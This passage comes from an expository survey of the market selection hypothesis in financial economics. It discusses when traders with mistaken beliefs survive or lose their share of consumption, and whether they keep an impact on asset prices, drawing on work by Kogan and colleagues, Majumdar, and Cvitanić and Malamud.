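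Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen in an economy without any risk, so it isn't a reward for boldness. In these models γ also measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. In a growing economy, someone with a low γ is content to consume little now and much later, and so ends up with most of the consumption. In a shrinking economy, someone with a high γ would end up with most of it.

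Muraviev adds habits, so traders compare their consumption with a standard of living that follows the economy. If γ is above 1, those who care more about keeping up bet more on good times. A habit strength of 0.1 on his scale lowers a trader's effective risk aversion from 5 to 4.6, enough to offset the five-point error above.

He also lets traders learn about growth from a public signal, and finds that a trader who wrongly dismisses the signal can outlast one who trusts it too much. In his example, the signal's true correlation with shocks to growth is one half, and a trader who treats it as pure noise survives against one who puts the correlation above 8/9. The index still ranks traders by the quality of their forecasts, but its ranking is not evidence that the survivor understands the economy better in any ordinary sense.

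### An experiment on saving and bias

One can observe whether biased people save too much or too little. Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, had subjects divide their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the Monty Hall problem. In its usual form, a prize is behind one of three doors, the player picks one, and a host who knows where the prize is opens a different door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three, though most people think the odds are even.

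Most subjects in the experiment's main treatment formed severely biased beliefs and systematically consumed too much, while the minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the optimal amount. The selection hypothesis could have failed if the biased subjects had invested more than the accurate ones. Accurate beliefs and sound saving went together, which favours the hypothesis more than theory alone would. In the models, a trader has one mistaken belief and otherwise plans perfectly, but people who get a probability puzzle wrong may well get the savings problem wrong for the same reason. However, the experiment is about who keeps wealth, and a subject who overconsumes in a laboratory puzzle differs considerably from an investor who is too optimistic about growth.

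### Selection by imitation

In all these models wealth moves between traders only through their own saving and investment. In Zhang's *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), traders instead copy whatever has performed well, and capital flows towards it. The market has two types of trader, those who are disciplined and those who rely on emotion or rules of thumb. Each type does better when it is rare, because disciplined traders profit from the others' mispricing and the others benefit from the liquidity that disciplined traders supply.

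In Zhang's example, the performance of disciplined traders is 1.6 − x and that of the rest is 1 + 0.6x, where x is the share of disciplined traders. The two are equal at x = 0.375, and the market settles there from any mixed starting point. If each group harms the other instead, the same share becomes a tipping point, and one group takes over.

The equation for how the shares change, known as replicator dynamics, can also describe ordinary markets. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, shows that consumption shares follow it when utility is logarithmic and both the economy and beliefs depend only on the current state. In that model, a trader's growth follows from his beliefs and the prices he faces. Zhang instead assumes the performance formulas directly, and the undisciplined traders survive because they are assumed to do better when they are rare. Blume and Easley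 had earlier complained that economists tend to pick replicator dynamics for such models "simply because it is there". Zhang's model also has no prices, so the undisciplined traders can survive in it without affecting prices.

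## Does the price effect hold outside the original model?

The 2006 economy pays a single dividend on its last day, and traders consume only then. Kogan and colleagues left the case with intermediate consumption, meaning consumption before the last day, to a later paper, *Market Selection*, which was a working paper in 2009 and appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2017. In this model, two traders with the same utility function and the same patience consume at every date forever and can trade claims on every outcome. They differ only in their beliefs, and ξ, the likelihood ratio of the less accurate belief to the more accurate one, goes to zero.

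### A stricter test

The sequel also defines price impact more strictly. Let m_t be the state price density at date t, and m*_t the state price density in a comparison economy where both traders hold the accurate belief. The inaccurate trader has no price impact if, for an interval of any fixed length s,

(m_{t+s} / m_t) / (m*_{t+s} / m*_t) → 1

with probability one as t grows. His belief must eventually stop changing how the state price density grows over the next year, or the next fifty. The comparison economy may start with a different division of wealth. A wrong belief moves wealth between the traders early on, and Kogan and colleagues did not want to count the lasting consequences of that transfer as an effect of the belief itself.

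By this test, the market selection hypothesis holds in two large classes of economies. One has a floor and a ceiling on total consumption, and the other has a ceiling on relative risk aversion, γ, that holds at every level of consumption. In both, the inaccurate trader loses his share of consumption and his price impact. The second class includes the constant relative risk aversion of the 2006 paper, so the persistent price impact found there does not occur here, even with the same preferences.

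The reason is easiest to see from the rule in the extinction proofs, u′(c_A)/u′(c_B) = λξ, where A is the accurate trader and B the inaccurate one. Taking logarithms gives

∫ γ(x)/x dx (from c_B to c_A) = −ln(λξ).

The right-hand side measures how far the two beliefs have diverged, and it grows without limit. If γ is constant, the left-hand side is γ ln(c_A/c_B), so c_A/c_B must also grow without limit. Once B's share of consumption falls to a small w, his presence raises A's marginal utility by only about γw. With γ = 5 and a share of 0.1 percent, the increase is about half a percent, and it goes to zero along with his share.

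### When risk aversion rises with consumption

Both steps can fail if γ has no ceiling. In one of the paper's examples, traders have logarithmic utility up to one unit of consumption and constant absolute risk aversion above it, so that γ(x) = x for anyone who consumes more than one unit. If both traders do, and λ is 1, the integral reduces to

c_A − c_B = |ln ξ|.

Disagreement now determines the difference between the traders' consumption instead of the ratio. If the economy grows faster than this difference, B's share recovers.

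Suppose total consumption starts at 1 and grows by 2 percent a year with a volatility of 5 percent, but B expects it to grow by 4.5 percent. If the surprises cancel out, B's share falls from one half to about 0.01 percent after 100 years. It then recovers to 21 percent after 200 years and 43 percent after 300, and approaches one half. Kogan and colleagues explain that as A pulls ahead, A becomes so much more risk-averse that B can catch up.

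By year 300, A's relative risk aversion is about 157, while the examples in the 2006 paper use values between 1 and 5. At that level, A would give up about 9.6 percent of his consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 percent.

In general, B's survival depends on how fast beliefs diverge compared with how fast the gap between the logarithms of the traders' marginal utilities grows. The gap is calculated by supposing that B has a given small share of consumption. B becomes extinct if, for every such share, the divergence of beliefs eventually exceeds the gap by a clear margin. He survives if risk aversion makes the gap grow faster than beliefs diverge.

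Kogan and colleagues illustrate this with the family

γ(x) = (1 + x)^α

in an economy that grows at a steady average rate, with a fixed error in B's belief. Risk aversion is constant when α = 0. It falls with consumption when α is negative, and in both cases B becomes extinct and has no price impact. For any α above 0 and up to 1, he survives and has price impact. They therefore call constant risk aversion a knife-edge case.

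That is true within this family, but another of their results puts the boundary slightly higher. In a steadily growing economy with a fixed error, B still becomes extinct even if risk aversion rises without limit, as long as it rises more slowly than the logarithm of consumption.

A small positive α also takes a very long time to make a difference. If α = 0.1, the surprises cancel out, and growth, volatility and error are the same as before, B has only about 0.01 percent of consumption after 2,000 years and 3 percent after 2,500. By then A's risk aversion is again above 100. Models with constant risk aversion are therefore a good guide to any period an economist could study, even if a slightly different utility function would reverse their result in the limit.

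With habits, B can survive even if risk aversion does not grow steadily. In another example, γ is one plus the ratio of a trader's consumption to last year's total. If yearly growth has a ceiling, so does γ, and B becomes extinct. He survives if occasional bursts of enormous growth keep pushing γ above the divergence of beliefs, because his share recovers each time. For this case, Kogan and colleagues use a distribution with a tail so heavy that average growth is infinite.

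### Survival without impact, and impact without survival

The volatility of the state price density equals A's risk aversion multiplied by the volatility of his consumption growth. It is also the highest Sharpe ratio any portfolio can have. B can affect this volatility with a very small share of consumption, as long as his share keeps fluctuating and A is risk-averse enough for the fluctuations to matter. B may have no effect if his share is large but steady.

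All four combinations of survival and price impact can occur with the utility function from the first example, where γ(x) = x when x is above one unit.

| Growth of total consumption | B's error | Does B survive? | Does he have price impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady percentage | Fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Steady percentage | Fades as he learns | Yes | No |
| Small fixed amount | Fixed | No | No |
| In step with the divergence of beliefs | Fixed | No | Yes |

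With steady percentage growth, A consumes half the total plus half of |ln ξ|, which multiplies the state price density by the square root of ξ. If A expects growth of 2 percent and B expects 4.5 percent, the market permanently prices risk as if everyone expected 3.25 percent.

If B is instead a Bayesian who does not initially know the growth rate, while A does, B's ξ still goes to zero. But ξ changes less and less over any fixed interval, so B's belief no longer affects how the state price density grows, even though he ends up with half of all consumption.

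In the third economy, total consumption grows by 0.02 units a year and |ln ξ| by 0.125. The gap between the traders' consumption cannot exceed total consumption, so B's consumption drops below one unit, where utility is logarithmic. From then on, his consumption shrinks by about 10 percent a year, and his price impact disappears as it shrinks. If total consumption had grown by more than 0.125 units a year, he would have survived.

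Price impact without survival requires a specially constructed economy. Kogan and colleagues set total consumption to approximately |ln ξ| + X, where X fluctuates between, say, 3 and 5, independently of the shocks the traders disagree about. A consumes |ln ξ| more than B, so B consumes about X/2. B's share of consumption goes to zero as |ln ξ| grows, but he still bears half of the fluctuations in X. If |ln ξ| and X both have a volatility of 0.5, the highest Sharpe ratio is 0.56. It would be 0.71 if A were alone and 0.35 if two accurate traders shared the economy, so neither comparison economy matches.

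This example is very contrived. The economy has to grow at exactly the rate at which the two beliefs diverge, which depends on the size of B's mistake. With the same output, B would keep a positive share of consumption if his mistake were slightly smaller, and would lose his price impact if it were slightly larger. The 2009 formula for X also needs correcting, because nothing in it pulls X towards the middle of its range. Without such a pull, X would eventually settle at one of its limits and the effect would fade.

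In the 2017 version, Kogan and colleagues say their mechanism separates survival from price impact in a broad class of economies. This claim is easier to accept for survival without price impact, which needs only a trader who learns, than for price impact without survival.

### How both papers can be right

The 2006 paper and its sequel reach different conclusions about constant risk aversion partly because a price is an average over outcomes. The strict test concerns what happens with probability one, but a variable such as the likelihood ratio ξ can go to zero with probability one while its average does not. For the 2006 paper's pessimist with η = −2 and a volatility of 15 percent, ξ after 400 years is about 0.000000015 if the surprises cancel out, but its expected value is exactly 1. Half of that value comes from outcomes with a combined probability of one in a billion. Kogan and colleagues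 note that some long-lived assets may therefore show a price impact even if the state price density passes their test.

Majumdar's formulas for logarithmic utility with intermediate consumption show the size of this effect. If the same pessimist has 1 percent of total consumption, a bond that pays one unit in ten years costs 0.6 percent more than it would without him, a 30-year bond 2.9 percent more, and a 100-year bond 89 percent more. When his share has fallen to 0.1 percent, the 100-year bond costs 9 percent more, but a 150-year bond costs 85 percent more. For any given maturity the effect disappears along with his share, as the strict test requires, but however small his share is, the effect remains at some longer maturity.

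The stock is different because it now pays dividends continuously. Cvitanić and Malamud show that with constant risk aversion, its price converges to the surviving trader's valuation, because discounting makes distant dividends count for little. With logarithmic utility and equal patience, the stock price is a fixed multiple of the current dividend, whatever the traders believe.

The 2006 result reappears in the forward price, the price traders agree on now for delivery of the stock at a later date. The stock price in the 2006 model is effectively a forward price, because the stock is a claim on one distant payment and is priced in bonds that mature on the same day. With logarithmic utility and an equal initial split, the forward price equals the stock price in that model multiplied by a constant. In the 400-year example, the pessimist has 0.12 percent of the wealth in year 150. The stock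 would then trade at its normal price, but a contract for delivery in year 400 would trade at 1.1 percent of its usual price, as the stock did in the 2006 model.

Intermediate consumption therefore narrows the result to assets that make a single payment far in the future. It also changes the role of risk aversion. By Cvitanić and Malamud's formulas, a pessimist who starts with the same consumption as the accurate trader still affects bonds after t years if they have more than

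|η|t / (2γ)

years left to run. With η = −2, that is t years for γ = 1 and a third of t for γ = 3. A higher γ thus makes the effect last longer, whereas in the 2006 model it made it shorter. There, both traders started with the same wealth whatever the horizon, which left a pessimist with γ above 1 less and less weight as the horizon grew.

The effect on bonds is much smaller if the pessimism fades. In Majumdar's main example, a pessimist with 5 percent of consumption initially underestimates growth by 3.4 percentage points, and her error shrinks to 0.6 points over 30 years. She raises the price of a 30-year bond by 1.8 percent, which lowers its annual yield by only 0.06 percentage points.

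Majumdar also finds that the trader's extinction and her influence on bond prices depend on different sums of her errors. Her consumption share goes to zero if the sum of her squared errors grows without limit, and optimism and pessimism both add to that sum. Her weight in the price of a distant bond depends on the plain sum, in which optimism and pessimism cancel. If she swings between the two in a regular 20-year cycle, she becomes extinct, but her weight in bond prices keeps rising and falling as maturity increases.

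### Survival under the risk-neutral measure

When traders consume only at the end, Cvitanić and Malamud test whether a trader has long-run price impact by checking whether the trader survives under the risk-neutral measure. Their proof uses effective risk aversion, γ − η, where γ is the trader's risk aversion and η is the bias in the trader's beliefs, which is negative for a pessimist. If a pessimist with γ = 1 and η = −2 were the only trader, the stock would have the same price as if the only trader had accurate beliefs and a risk aversion of 3.

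The stock's Sharpe ratio equals the dividend's volatility times the risk-neutral expectation of the traders' average effective risk aversion at the final date. The average gives more weight to traders who are wealthier or less risk-averse. A trader drops out of the formula only if the risk-neutral expectation of his share of final wealth goes to zero.

This result is consistent with the 2006 finding and explains it. A trader's present share of wealth is also an average of his possible final shares, with each outcome weighted by its state price times the size of the economy. The risk-neutral average leaves out the size of the economy. A pessimist's claims pay off when the economy is tiny, so they add almost nothing to his present share of wealth but a great deal to the risk-neutral average.

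The more useful part of the theorem extends it to many traders with different risk aversions. The trader whose effective risk aversion is closest to 1 ends up with all the wealth. Traders with higher effective risk aversions than that trader set the Sharpe ratio in turn, from highest to lowest. The switch from one trader to the next happens at a fraction of the horizon equal to 2 divided by the sum of their two effective risk aversions. For the two traders in the 2006 model, this fraction is λ_S.

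An optimist who loses his wealth can therefore have a price impact, which was impossible with equal risk aversion. For example, if an accurate trader has γ = 2 and an optimist has γ = 6 and η = 2, the optimist's effective risk aversion is 4. With a volatility of 15 percent, the optimist keeps the Sharpe ratio at 0.60 for the first third of the horizon, after which it drops to 0.30.

But most of this effect comes from his risk aversion. Cvitanić and Malamud count any influence of a trader's characteristics as price impact, so a very cautious trader with true beliefs also has price impact. If the optimistic trader had true beliefs, the Sharpe ratio would be 0.90 for the first quarter of the horizon and 0.30 afterwards. His optimism lowers the ratio at first and then briefly raises it.

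With at least three traders, an optimist can also lose his wealth, have no effect on prices and still change what another trader buys. Cvitanić and Malamud conclude from this that influence on prices and influence on portfolios are separate. Suppose three traders all have γ = 5, with η at 4.2, 5 and 7. The trader with η = 4.2 ends up with the wealth and alone determines prices. From about 9 to 44 percent of the way through the horizon, the most optimistic trader holds extra stock worth 64 percent of his wealth, as a hedge against outcomes in which the trader with η = 5 has become rich and changed future returns.

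With a continuous range of traders, the price impact may last until the final date. If effective risk aversion runs from 1 up to some high value, each trader who loses influence is replaced by one with slightly lower effective risk aversion. Once the most risk-averse traders have lost their influence, the Sharpe ratio after a fraction λ of the horizon is σ/λ, where σ is volatility. Cvitanić and Malamud call such an effect permanent, but it shrinks over time. With a volatility of 15 percent, the Sharpe ratio is 0.30 halfway through the horizon and 0.17 after nine tenths of it, compared with 0.15 if the surviving trader were alone. If the lowest effective risk aversion in the market is 2 instead of 1, the effect ends halfway through.
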